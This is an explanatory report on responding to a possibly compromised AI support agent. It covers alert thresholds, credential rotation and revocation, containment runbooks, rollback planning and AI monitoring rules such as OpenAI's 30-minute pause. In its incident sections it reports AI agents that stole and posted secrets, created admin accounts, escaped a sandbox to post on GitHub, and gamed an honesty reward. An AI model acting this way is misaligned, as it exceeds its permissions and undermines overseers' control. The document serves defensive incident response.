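An alert is evidence of compromise only if it is more common when the threat is real than when it isn't. If the probability p of a real threat is 0.3, the odds are 3 to 7. An alert that is four times as likely when the threat is real raises those odds to 12 to 7, a probability of 12/19, or about 0.63. That is above 0.4, the probability at which the company would disable the credential.

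An hour without an alert lowers the odds that the threat is real. Suppose the alert appears in 60% of hours when the threat is real and in 15% when it isn't. The chance of an hour without an alert is then 40% if the threat is real and 85% if it isn't, so each such hour multiplies the odds of a real threat by 0.47 (40/85).

| What the company sees | p afterwards | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | Remove write access |
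| An alert in the first hour | 0.63 | Disable the credential |
| One quiet hour | 0.17 | Keep write access off |
| Two quiet hours | 0.09 | Keep write access off |
| Three quiet hours | 0.04 | Restore write access |

The factor of four is a guess, but the decision to disable doesn't depend much on it, because any alert more than about 1.6 times as likely with a real threat as without one would push p past 0.4. Counting the same evidence twice is a worse mistake than misjudging the factor. If two monitors both react to one stray read and the company treats them as independent, it will calculate p as 0.87 instead of 0.63.

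The figures for quiet hours are less reliable because they assume that a real threat keeps producing alerts. A patient intruder doesn't, and Cloudflare's attacker was silent for nearly two days before copying the support cases. Three quiet hours might rule out a faulty search tool that runs on every ticket, but they are much weaker evidence against an intruder.

The company can use the same figures to decide whether to watch the agent for another hour without restricting it. Suppose the alert can appear only while the agent has write access. There is a 28.5% chance of seeing it in the next hour. If it appeared, the company would disable the credential instead of keeping the restriction, which would save about $926 an hour. The hour of watching would therefore save an average of $264 for each hour the incident continued afterwards. Since it costs $1,400, it is worthwhile only if the incident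 would continue for more than about five hours afterwards. If the restricted agent would trigger the same alert, watching it unrestricted is never worth the cost on these figures.

### Acting at a threshold

Optimal stopping is the mathematical study of when to stop gathering evidence and act. Waiting during an incident brings more information but also lets harm continue. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (Hammar and Stadler, 2021) applies the theory to a network that serves customers while an intruder may be inside it. The defender never sees the intruder, so it counts alerts and login attempts every 30 seconds, updates the probability of an intrusion, and decides whether to take the next action or keep watching.

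The defender can take three actions, always in the same order. It first revokes all user certificates, then blocks the addresses the detection system has flagged, and then blocks all outside traffic, which also cuts off the customers. Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy gives each action a higher threshold than the action before it, provided that more alerts are always stronger evidence of an intrusion. The support agent's thresholds of 0.067 and 0.4 follow the same pattern, although they come from a simpler calculation.

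Hammar and Stadler tested the idea by building a working copy of a 31-component network and running three scripted attackers against it. They measured normal and hostile traffic for about a week (21,000 steps) and used the measurements to train the defender in simulation. The trained defender stopped nearly all the intrusions and rarely acted before one had begun. It did much better than a defender that acted on every alert. It was more likely to act too early against the two quieter attackers, whose alerts looked much like ordinary traffic.

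Several assumptions made the defender's job easier than a real responder's. Each step had a 1% chance of starting an intrusion, so one began after 50 minutes on average. Real intrusions are far rarer, so an alert on a real network is more likely to be false. The attackers followed fixed scripts whatever the defender did, and the defender learned when to act but not which action to choose. Each evaluation also used only five runs on the copied network.

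Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023) gives the attacker its own strategy, which required different mathematics. The paper also suggests using the calculated times to decide when software should act and when it should call a human. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* adds a way to study defenders who model the situation incorrectly, as the company may have done with its factor of four.

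In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) let the defender choose both what to do and when to do it. They copied the control network of a small plant with two water tanks, where an attacker moves through the operators' computers to tamper with the tanks. The defender incurs a penalty of 2 for resetting one computer, 3 for resetting one tank's process, and 12 for resetting everything. Each tampered tank adds a penalty of 10 per step. One of the three attackers adapts by avoiding whatever the defender has recently reset.

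In simulation, a defender trained to estimate the attacker's progress from network traffic did better than a simple threshold rule against all three attackers. On the copied network, its total penalty was close to that of a defender that could see everything. The threshold rule probably does worse because it compares the harm from a single step with the full penalty for a reset. A compromised computer adds a penalty of 1.5 per step and resetting it adds 2, so the rule can leave the attacker there even though two steps of waiting add 3. The company's hourly comparison has the same weakness if the next hour could be worse than this one.

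Le and Stadler's results apply to one small system, in which every action takes effect immediately. Le and Stadler also left operational safety for later work, so the strategy is not yet ready for use in a real plant.

### Intruders who react

Restricting first can be the wrong choice if it warns an intruder who can still do serious damage. Let q be the chance that an intruder notices the restriction and responds by copying every record, and let L be the loss if they do. At p = 0.3, this risk adds 0.3qL to the $1,600 that an hour of restriction costs.

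As q rises, disabling the credential is the first option to become better than the restriction. It costs only $400 more for the hour, and if the credential is the intruder's only way in, disabling it leaves them no chance to react. With a loss of $20,000, the company should disable the credential straight away if q is above about 7%.

Unrestricted watching becomes the best choice only if the intruder would also keep access after the disabling, for example through a second account that nobody has found. Both cuts would then provoke the same reaction. Watching costs $1,400 an hour more than restricting, but it avoids the $20,000 loss if the company finds the second account in that hour and closes both routes together. Watching is worthwhile when q is above 23% if the company is sure to find the account, or above 47% if it has an even chance.

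These figures also limit how long to watch. If the intruder is certain to react, avoiding the reaction is worth 0.3 × $20,000, or $6,000, which pays for a little over four hours of watching. The calculation also assumes that the intruder doesn't start the bulk copy anyway. For a faulty search tool, q is zero, so the original advice to restrict first still applies.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes monitors that read its models' written reasoning and actions, and page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams are paged and can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. They may also end it sooner. OpenAI said it was working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time.

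The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI's responders couldn't have called the 27 June alert false, so under the rule they would have been expected to pause the run. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the logged theft of 956 secrets.

An agent can still do a lot in thirty minutes. On 26 June, agents created their two administrator accounts within 22 minutes of taking over the package service. On 11 July, they posted Hugging Face's secrets for other agents 26 minutes after obtaining them. The total delay can also exceed half an hour, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within a further 30 minutes after the concerning activity surfaces.

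OpenAI missed its own limit within a month. On 20 September, a research model reached an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the access after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. The run stopped only after about two and a half hours. Even if that time is counted from the access, the pause came more than an hour and a half late. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, reports that a mechanism meant to stop the training automatically had failed and engineers had to stop the run by hand.

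OpenAI also found that staff or software had misread some alerts. According to Mediafax, when an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, its attempt to get out was treated as a failure, even though its requests had reached outside services. The definition of a "false" alert used during the watch window needs to exclude any case where an agent reached the internet, even if it found nothing useful there.

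After training resumed in October, OpenAI launched Control Room to stop research tasks faster. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, every research task has an identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before returning an answer. Once someone stops the task, Control Room denies these requests. The software stores each permission briefly, so a stop can take up to 35 seconds. A monitoring model can also trigger the stop itself, and if Control Room fails, no model runs until it is back.

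Control Room stops the model's output, but containment requires more than that. In July, agents left a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the model would have cut off new commands, but the script would have kept running and the stolen credentials would have stayed valid.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also faced this deadline. On 28 July it found that an OpenAI model under evaluation had used real accounts and services outside the test. OpenAI reports that the institute stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it. A one-hour limit was therefore achievable by hand, at least for an outside tester with a small number of machines.

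### A longer or shorter limit

A longer limit on watching gives responders more time to clear false alarms, so they pause fewer harmless workloads, but it also allows real compromises to do more harm. The best limit depends on how often alerts are real, how much harm a compromise or a pause would cause, and how quickly responders can investigate.

Suppose that a workload is paused if an alert is still unsettled after T minutes. One alert in 20 is real, a real compromise costs $10,000 an hour until the pause, and pausing a harmless workload costs $2,000. Investigators clear a false alarm in ten minutes on average, and the chance that it is still unsettled after T minutes is e^(−T/10). The expected cost of an alert is then 0.05 × 10,000 × T/60 for harm, plus 0.95 × 2,000 × e^(−T/10) for unnecessary pauses. The total is lowest when T is about 31 minutes.

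| If in fact ... | Best limit |
|---|---|
| The original estimates are right | 31 minutes |
| One alert in 100 is real | 48 minutes |
| One alert in five is real | 16 minutes |
| Harm is ten times as costly | 8 minutes |
| A pause costs $200 | 8 minutes |
| A pause costs $20,000 | 54 minutes |
| Clearing a false alarm takes 20 minutes on average | 49 minutes |

OpenAI hasn't published the figures behind its 30-minute rule. The figures in the table are invented, so the match is a coincidence. The table is more useful for showing that a tenfold error in estimating how bad the harm or a pause would be shifts the limit by only 23 minutes.

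The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. An attacker who can copy everything in three minutes will finish before any reasonable limit, so the responder needs an automatic stop or a restriction already in place. The formula also leaves out how frequent false alarms affect staff. Under OpenAI's rule, they can avoid a pause only by declaring the alert false, so staff who are tired of losing work have a reason to do that too readily. Asking them to write down their evidence would make this harder.

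Better monitoring would reduce false alarms, but it takes computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. The system passes suspicious activity to an automated investigator before paging anyone, which should spare staff some false alarms.

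When a pause causes little disruption and is easy to undo, there is little reason to investigate first. OpenAI describes a monitor that can pause a model's session as soon as it detects a possible breach of the rules and ask the user to review it. If it was a false alarm, the user resumes the session. This works better for a coding task with one user than for a support desk, where a pause leaves every customer waiting.

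The company could split the decision about its support agent into two steps. Software would remove write access at the first severe alert. If staff found half an hour later that the alert was false, the removal would have cost $200 in manual refunds. The on-call engineer would use that half hour to decide whether to disable the credential, while the export, the report and the fraud check kept running.

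## Can a compromised credential stay valid while services move off it?

If the on-call engineer decides to end the shared credential, the company can revoke it immediately or keep it working for an hour or two while staff move services to new credentials. The second option, called rotation with overlap, avoids an outage, but anyone who has stolen the old credential can use it until the overlap ends.

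### Rotation with overlap, step by step

In routine rotations, engineers keep the old and new credentials valid at the same time to avoid downtime. If someone may have stolen the old credential, engineers also need to restrict it and set a deadline for revoking it.

1. Issue a new credential, preferably a separate one for each consumer. Store it where neither the suspect workload nor the old credential can reach it.
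2. Restrict the old credential to the machines and actions of its known consumers. Remove any right to create other credentials or read stored secrets.
3. Move each consumer to its new credential.
4. Confirm that each consumer now uses the new credential, from the logs of the system that accepts it.
5. Disable the old credential by a fixed time, even if a consumer has not moved.
6. Wait, and look for refused attempts to use it. Each one comes from a forgotten consumer or a thief.
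7. Delete it.

Moving a service to a new credential can mean replacing many copies of the old one. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed data from machines infected by the npm worm of November 2025 and found that each secret that still worked appeared, on average, in about eight places on the same machine.

With immediate revocation, staff disable the old credential first, and each service stays down until they move it to a new one. Cloudflare did this after the Drift thefts, then began replacing its new secrets weekly. Weekly replacement limits how long a stolen secret is useful, but only if the thief can't read the replacement. A new token stored in Drift's cloud account might have been stolen like the old ones.

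### When the overlap is too dangerous

Moving the services takes about as long either way, so the company can compare hourly costs, which are again invented. On an afternoon when no other job is due, disabling the credential costs $1,200 an hour, all from the support agent's outage. An overlap without write access costs $400 an hour for manual refunds, plus pr, where p is the probability of a real threat and r is the hourly harm, in dollars, that such a threat could still do. The overlap is cheaper if 400 + pr is less than 1,200, or r is less than 800/p.

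At p = 0.3, the overlap is the better choice only if the restrictions leave less than about $2,670 of harm an hour. Removing write access alone leaves $4,000, so the company should disable the credential at once if it can do nothing more. Suppose it also accepts the credential only from known machines and limits the agent to the records of the customer in the ticket, and this reduces the harm to $500 an hour. The overlap then costs $550 an hour and is the better choice. If the company is certain of a theft, the restrictions must leave less than $800 of harm an hour.

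This comparison doesn't work for a credential that gives its holder access to other credentials. If a thief can use the old credential to read its replacement, the replacement is compromised as soon as staff store it. The company then has to revoke the old one first and accept the outage. It should do the same if a thief could use the credential to copy data in bulk within minutes and the system can't restrict it.

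### Cloudflare deleted a key its service still needed

Jones (2025), in *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025*, describes a routine key rotation that went wrong with no attacker involved. The gateway for R2, Cloudflare's file storage service, uses a key to log in to the storage systems behind it. At 19:49 UTC engineers created a new key and kept the old one valid to avoid downtime. Half an hour later they deployed the new key but left out the part of the command that selects the production environment, so the key went to a development copy of the gateway. At 20:37 they deleted the old key, which the production gateway was still using.

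The deletion took time to reach the storage systems, so errors did not start until 21:38. For the next hour and seven minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed worldwide. Other Cloudflare products depend on R2, so image uploads failed, live video went down, and some logs arrived up to 70 minutes late.

The engineers first suspected that the new key was spreading too slowly. They created another key and deployed it at 22:30, again leaving out the same part of the command. Six minutes later they found the mistake in the release history. They then deployed to the right place, which restored service at 22:45.

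The overlap had lasted 48 minutes, long enough to move one gateway, but nobody had checked which key the gateway was using. Cloudflare's procedure called for monitoring only after the deletion. Its logs now include the last characters of the key's ID, and engineers must match them in the storage system's logs before deleting the old key, a check that would have prevented this outage.

If someone had stolen the key, they could have kept using it for up to an hour after the engineers deleted it. Responders should therefore try the old credential themselves to confirm that the system refuses it.

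### Trivy's attackers kept a way in

Trivy is an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Developers often run it in build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish software, and these tend to hold many credentials. According to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers took a privileged token from Trivy's own pipeline in late February 2026. The Trivy team replaced credentials on 1 March, but the replacement was "not fully comprehensive", and the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked.

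On 19 March the attacker used that access to publish a malicious version of the scanner and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on a widely used Trivy add-on to code that steals credentials. The team discovered the attack about three hours later and removed the malicious files. But two rounds of containment had failed to shut the attacker out, and on 22 March the attacker published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

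OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, offers a more specific explanation for the first failure. The team didn't revoke all the credentials at once, and during the few days the rotation took, an attacker with a working token could have read the new secrets. The entry presents this only as a possibility, and Aqua's account doesn't confirm it. Neither account says the team left old credentials valid to protect services, so the incident didn't test a planned overlap with a restricted credential. It is still a good reason to make sure the old credential can't be used to read its replacement.

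### How the harm reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an AI gateway, which lets applications use many companies' models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. These versions searched the machines they were installed on for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that the company believes the compromise began with Trivy. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the malicious versions to a token exposed through Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, describe a plausible mechanism in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026). They say LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy without pinning its version, in an environment that also held permanent credentials for publishing software. The link to Trivy is therefore well supported, although LiteLLM's investigation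 was still open when it published its accounts.

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI says two hours and 32 minutes and counts more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's duration is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the registry and breaks the delay down into the time before the first report and the time it took to respond. Many downloads were probably automated, so the number of affected organisations is likely to be much smaller.

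The malicious Trivy versions appeared between 19 and 22 March, so the attacker probably held LiteLLM's publishing token for at least a day before using it. PyPI recommends replacing permanent tokens with short-lived ones that publishers have to use immediately. A stolen short-lived token would probably have expired by 24 March, though malware in the pipeline could still have used it immediately.

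LiteLLM deleted or replaced the affected keys and others close to them, and paused new releases. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that LiteLLM resumed releases after a forensic audit by Mandiant.

### Why ending a key may not end access

The European Commission was another victim of the Trivy compromise, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. On 19 March an attacker obtained one of the Commission's AWS keys and used it to create a new access key for an existing user. Disabling only the stolen key would have left the new one working. The Commission disabled both on 25 March, a day after the first alerts. CERT-EU observed no service interruptions, but the attacker had already copied about 92 GB of compressed data.

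Responders therefore need to list every key, account and access grant created with the old credential since the earliest possible date of the theft. They also need to deal with session tokens, which many systems issue in exchange for a credential and which work independently of it until they expire. Some AWS sessions can last 12 hours, so a thief who opened one at noon could keep working until midnight, even if the company disabled the key at 12:05.

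OAuth often uses two tokens. Software sends an access token with each request and uses a longer-lived refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires. If responders revoke only the access token, a thief can use the refresh token to get another. If they revoke only the refresh token, the current access token may still work until it expires, often about an hour later.

To end sessions early on AWS, responders can add a rule that denies every action to sessions issued before a set time. With a 3 p.m. cutoff, a session issued at 2:50 loses access, while one issued at 3:05 works normally.

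The rule blocks legitimate sessions too. A program that already has its new credential can log in again and continue, but one that keeps reusing its old session will fail until that session expires or someone restarts the program. A half-finished billing export will stop, and staff will have to remove any partial file before rerunning it.

The company should disable the old credential before it sets the cutoff. Otherwise a thief can log in after the cutoff and get a session that the rule allows. If disabling needs several minutes to take effect, as deletion did at Cloudflare, the company should wait until the system refuses the old credential before setting the cutoff.

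| Action | What it ends | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the old credential | New logins with it | Open sessions; other credentials created with it |
| Revoke a refresh token | Renewal of access | The current access token, until it expires |
| Deny sessions issued before a set time | All older sessions, legitimate or not | Permanent keys; sessions opened later |
| Disable credentials created since the theft | New logins with those credentials | Sessions already opened with them |

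### How long leaked credentials stay valid

Without a deadline, an overlap can last for years. GitGuardian tracks secrets that developers accidentally publish in code on GitHub. Of those it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. At that rate, half of the remaining secrets would still work after about eight more years.

According to GitGuardian, 66% of secrets leaked in 2023 are still valid, compared with 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. Owners seem to revoke a leaked secret fairly soon or not at all. About 23% of the 2025 secrets stopped working within roughly a year, while the share of 2022 secrets still valid fell by only about six percentage points in the most recent year.

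GitGuardian says teams leave leaked secrets active because they can't replace them without breaking something. This is plausible, but its tests show only whether a secret works, and many of the working secrets may belong to abandoned projects whose owners have forgotten them. GitGuardian also sells tools for managing secrets, so it benefits when companies are alarmed about leaks.

There is less evidence on AI keys. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before, but doesn't report what share stayed valid. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when GitGuardian found them. These secrets include database passwords as well as AI keys, and the share that worked may be higher because GitGuardian can't test every kind of secret.

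In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the pages of about 10 million websites for keys. They found 1,037 apparent OpenAI keys, of which 181 still worked, and believe the owners had already revoked or replaced the rest. GitGuardian's much higher percentages are compatible with this, because they count only secrets that worked when it first found them.

Across the 14 services that Demir and colleagues tested, working credentials had been publicly visible for an average of 12 months. About half of the exposed credentials disappeared from the pages within two weeks after the researchers emailed the website owners. But removing a credential from a web page doesn't invalidate it, so anyone who has copied it can still use it.

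### Moving the four consumers

Suppose the engineer decides at 2 p.m. to end the shared credential, an hour after staff removed the agent's write access. The observation window ends at 4 p.m., so the overlap can last two hours at most. Staff limit the old credential to read-only use from the four known machines, remove any right it has to create credentials, and issue four new credentials. The nightly export is due at 1 a.m., after the overlap ends.

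| Order | Consumer | What its new credential allows | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Support agent | Reads about the customer in the ticket | 4 p.m. |
| 2 | Nightly export | Bulk reads of billing records | 1 a.m. |
| 3 | Fraud check | Reads of payments; writing of findings | As soon as possible, because it can run on any day |
| 4 | Month-end report | Reads of monthly totals | The end of the month |

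The agent should move first, even though it is the suspect, because it is the only one of the four that uses the credential all day. The new credential goes to the small program that filters the agent's record requests, so the agent never holds it. The next ticket should produce a log entry under the new credential within minutes.

Once the agent has moved off the old credential, no known consumer needs it that afternoon unless a fraud check falls due. The engineer can disable it immediately instead of waiting until 4 p.m. Staff then confirm that the records system rejects it, end the older sessions, and disable any credentials created with it.

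Staff can move the other three jobs after the cut. This also makes their tests more reliable, because a job that succeeds during the overlap may still be using the old credential. Staff start each job by hand on a single record and check the log for the new credential's ID. For the fraud check, they also write a test finding, since a successful read wouldn't show whether the new credential can write. If this takes two hours, there is less than a 1% chance that the fraud check will fall due in the meantime.

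If the agent's move fails, the engineer still disables the old credential at 4 p.m., and customers wait for answers until staff fix the problem. If clear evidence of theft emerges before 4 p.m., the engineer disables the credential immediately, and the remaining steps can follow the same order. In this example, the overlap only avoids the agent's downtime while staff set up its new access, which would cost about $600 if setup took half an hour.

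The company then keeps the old credential disabled for at least 35 days before deleting it. The month-end report will run in that time, and there is about a 97% chance that a fraud check will too. If staff missed a copy of the old credential in either job, it would probably show up as a refused login. A copy in a yearly tax job could take a year to show up. The company could keep the credential disabled that long at little risk if only a few people can re-enable it.

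## Recording the configuration and planning the way back

Containment steps overwrite settings that the company will need later. Staff changed the support agent's list of tools to remove its write access, and changed an access policy to disable the shared credential. If nobody saved the earlier settings, the company will struggle to undo those steps or to find out why the agent read other customers' records.

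The record should cover these items, listed roughly in the order in which they disappear.

| What to record | Details that people forget | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Live sessions | Documents the agent has loaded; tool calls in progress | When the process stops |
| Queued and scheduled work | Number of retries; next run time of each job | When a worker takes the job, or the job expires |
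| Tools and permissions | Tool versions; limits such as the largest refund | When staff restrict the agent |
| Access policies | Every account and key the policy covers | When staff change the policy |
| Network rules | Temporary exceptions | When staff isolate the workload |
| Memory and document store | Who or what wrote each entry, and when | At the next edit or cleanup |
| System prompt | Text that other software inserts at run time | At the next deployment |
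| Model version or checkpoint | Settings such as temperature; the exact version | When the provider retires it or staff delete it |

Killing a process destroys its live sessions, which usually exist only in the running program's memory. Freezing the process keeps them, if the system allows it. Cutting off access replaces the existing access policies and network rules, but saving them beforehand is easy to put off because they can otherwise last for years.

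A company that rents its model can save the exact version name and the settings, but not the model itself. The provider may retire that version before anyone reruns the suspect tickets.

Using the invented figures from earlier, an unrestricted agent has an expected cost of $3,000 an hour, so leaving it unrestricted during five minutes of recording has an expected cost of $250. The company can reduce that by saving the tool settings first, then removing write access, and then saving everything else. If a bulk copy is already under way, staff should block it immediately and accept a less complete record.

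Staff should keep the record in storage that neither the agent nor anyone using the shared credential can write to. OpenAI's agents had administrator control of the package service in July, so they could have altered any record stored there. Staff should also compute a fingerprint of each file (a short code that changes if the file does) and store the fingerprints somewhere else. The record should identify each credential without containing it, because otherwise anyone who stole the record could use the credentials.

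### AWS's containment runbooks

A runbook is a prepared procedure, often a script. AWS publishes one for containing an identity, which is the user account or role under which a person or program acts. It works in four steps:

1. It starts as a dry run, which lists the planned changes without making them. The responder has to turn this mode off to contain anything, and someone in a hurry could mistake the preview for the real cut.
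2. It saves the identity's policies and login settings to a storage bucket, after checking whether the public could read or write there. Only accounts that the responder names, plus the one running the script, may open the backup.
3. It makes the cut. For a user, it disables the access keys, removes password login, and adds a policy that denies older sessions. For a role, it adds only the policy.
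4. In restore mode, it reads the backup and tries to put the old settings back.

Because the policy denies only older sessions, responders who contain a role should also remove the suspect workload's right to request new ones.

AWS warns that a restore may fail and leave the identity in an inconsistent state, and the runbook explains how to finish the restore manually. AWS also "strongly recommends against reactivating a compromised key", because nobody can verify the key's integrity. Restore mode does not reactivate disabled keys unless the responder chooses to.

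The company can follow the same advice with its shared credential. If the month-end report fails because it contains a forgotten copy of the old credential, staff should replace it with a new one, even though turning the old one back on would be quicker.

Two of AWS's *Support Automation Workflow (SAW) Runbook* articles describe equivalent procedures for a rented machine and a storage bucket. Both also begin with a dry run by default, and both articles include the same warning about failed restores.

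| Runbook | What it saves | What it blocks | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Policies and login settings | Older sessions; for a user, keys and password login too | Programs that use other identities |
| Machine | Firewall settings; a disk image, if requested | Network traffic | Work inside the machine; use of its credentials elsewhere |
| Storage | Access policies and ownership settings | All access except by named roles | Use of existing copies |

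The machine runbook switches the machine to a temporary firewall group that allows all access, then to one that isolates it, probably because an ordinary rule change can leave existing connections open. The machine may briefly accept more traffic than it did before the incident. If the machine belongs to a group that grows and shrinks with demand, the runbook also puts it on standby.

The storage runbook can isolate a single file, according to AWS. If the company suspected that one document contained a hidden instruction, it could block that document and leave the rest of the agent's library available.

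AWS's machine article calls the undo mode "Release" in some places and "Restore" in others, a small inconsistency that a team should discover in a rehearsal. None of the three runbooks specifically saves the system prompt, the agent's memory or the queue of tickets, so the company needs its own script to save them.

### How a rollback can bring the danger back

Restoring an old configuration also restores any faults it had. The saved policy for the support agent allowed it to read other customers' records, so restoring that policy would allow it again. Restoring the search tool would help only if the saved version predates the faulty update.

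Saved memory can bring back a planted instruction. In a test in *From Storage to Steering* (2026), an agent went back to following a malicious instruction after a user had corrected it in conversation, because the instruction was still in its long-term memory. The support agent should therefore return with an empty memory. Staff can restore old entries after reading them, though for a while the agent will lack information it used to have.

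*Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that rolling an agent's files back to an earlier version may not roll back other state that affects security. Staff should repeat any safety check after a restore, since the earlier result may apply to a different version of the files. They should also search the restored storage for credentials, like the stolen keys that agents left on OpenAI's package service.

A paused queue keeps harmful jobs as well as useful ones. If a ticket with a hidden instruction was waiting when staff paused the agent, the agent will read it soon after they resume it. Some schedulers also run missed jobs as soon as staff turn the schedule back on, so a daily billing export that was off for two weeks might start 14 times at once.

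Even a harmless backlog takes time to clear. If the company pauses the agent for ten hours while 30 tickets arrive each hour, 300 tickets will be waiting when it restarts. If the agent can then handle 40 an hour while 30 still arrive, clearing the backlog will take 30 hours. Staff may be tempted to raise the agent's limits to catch up, which would weaken the restrictions when staff most need to watch it closely.

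### Actions that a rollback cannot undo

Many agent frameworks (the software that runs an agent's steps) let operators return an agent to an earlier saved point and try again. This restores the agent but not the systems it has acted on.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested what happens when an agent is restored after it has already made a payment. A bank can recognise a repeated request by its reference number. But after a restore, the agent writes the request again and may invent a new number, in which case the bank pays twice. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one.

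The experiment used one model and a simulated bank, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems, such as repeated tool calls and resent emails, in all 12 frameworks they surveyed.

A restore can also bring back used approvals. If the state was saved before the agent used a single-use approval, the restored agent has the approval again and no memory of using it. In the experiment, both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature, but all attempts failed when the service kept its own list of used approvals.

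The company can apply both lessons to refunds. The refund system should create the reference number from the ticket and the order, so that a repeated request gets the same number. It should also record which approvals it has accepted. Before restarting the agent, staff should compare the payment records with the tickets, because the agent may have paid a customer just before the pause and never marked the ticket as finished.

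The company can undo most of its own containment steps by restoring a permission, a network rule or a disabled account. It can only try to compensate for many of the agent's actions:

- After a false refund, it can ask for the money back.
- After a wrong message, it can send a correction, but the customer may already have acted on the message.
- After someone copies records, it can warn the people affected and replace any passwords in them.

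Deletions are an exception on systems that delay them, as Railway's now does.

An incident in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how quickly an action can become permanent. OpenAI told a model to post the results of a coding benchmark only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions said to post on GitHub, so the model bypassed its sandbox restrictions and posted there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record submissions cite it, including one from a rival company's model.

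Containment can also cause permanent losses. If the fraud check doesn't run for two weeks, staff can run it afterwards, but some of the money may be gone.

### A rollback plan for the support agent

Suppose the company writes its plan at 3 p.m. By then, staff have disabled the shared credential. The agent's memory is empty, and it can read only the records of the customer in the ticket. People are issuing refunds by hand.

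Refunds should return to the agent only after staff have fixed the cause and the agent has handled copies of the saved tickets without asking for a record outside them. The agent should handle these copies in a test version of the refund system, because replaying them in the real one could pay customers again.

The head of security makes the decision. The head of support can ask for refunds to be turned back on but can't approve the request, since the support team has the most to gain from a quick answer. The on-call engineer may reverse any step without asking either of them.

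The deadline is 10 a.m. the next day. If staff haven't found the cause by then, the agent stays read-only and the head of security sets a new deadline. If staff never isolate one cause, the company could make the limit on records permanent and let the agent propose refunds for a person to approve.

| Order | What returns | Earliest time | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The export, fraud check and month-end report, each with its own credential | 3 p.m. | A successful test with the new credential |
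| 2 | Tickets that have been waiting | 5 p.m. | Staff have removed suspicious tickets and matched the rest with payment records |
| 3 | Refunds up to $50, with human approval | 10 a.m. the next day | Both parts of the trigger |
| 4 | Refunds without approval, up to the old limit | One week later | No request outside a ticket during that week |
| 5 | Old memory entries | After step 4 | A person has read each entry |

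The three other jobs come first because they were never under suspicion and the export is due at 1 a.m. Memory comes last because the agent can work without it and it is a plausible place for a hidden instruction.

If the agent requests a record outside its ticket, or the log stops arriving, the engineer removes the agent's write access again. The engineer doesn't automatically do this when something tries to use the old credential, because the attempt may come from a forgotten job. Staff should identify the caller before they give it a new credential.

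### Stopping a training run between checkpoints

A training run can restart only from a checkpoint, so stopping it between checkpoints loses the work done since the last one. If 1,000 processors have run for 40 minutes since then, the loss is 1,000 × 40/60, or about 667 processor-hours. At a hypothetical price of $3 per processor-hour, the loss is worth $2,000. If the run saves a checkpoint every hour, stopping all 1,000 processors at a random time loses 500 processor-hours on average.

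Waiting 20 minutes for the next hourly checkpoint would save the $2,000. The wait is worthwhile only if the expected harm during it is less than $2,000, a rate of $6,000 an hour. If the chance of a real threat is 30%, waiting is worthwhile only if a real threat would do less than $20,000 of harm an hour.

The work may have little value anyway. If the model learned the unwanted behaviour during those 40 minutes, the team would keep a checkpoint from that period only as evidence.

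Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a much larger loss that the company chose to accept. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint from before the model learned this behaviour. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the run, but on 1,000 processors, three days would be 72,000 processor-hours.

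Anthropic also changed the training environments, the practice tasks in which the model had learned the behaviour. Restoring the old checkpoint alone would probably have led to the same result. In early July, OpenAI made roughly the opposite mistake. It rebuilt its package server but resumed evaluations of a model that had already learned to misuse it.

### Two staged returns in 2026

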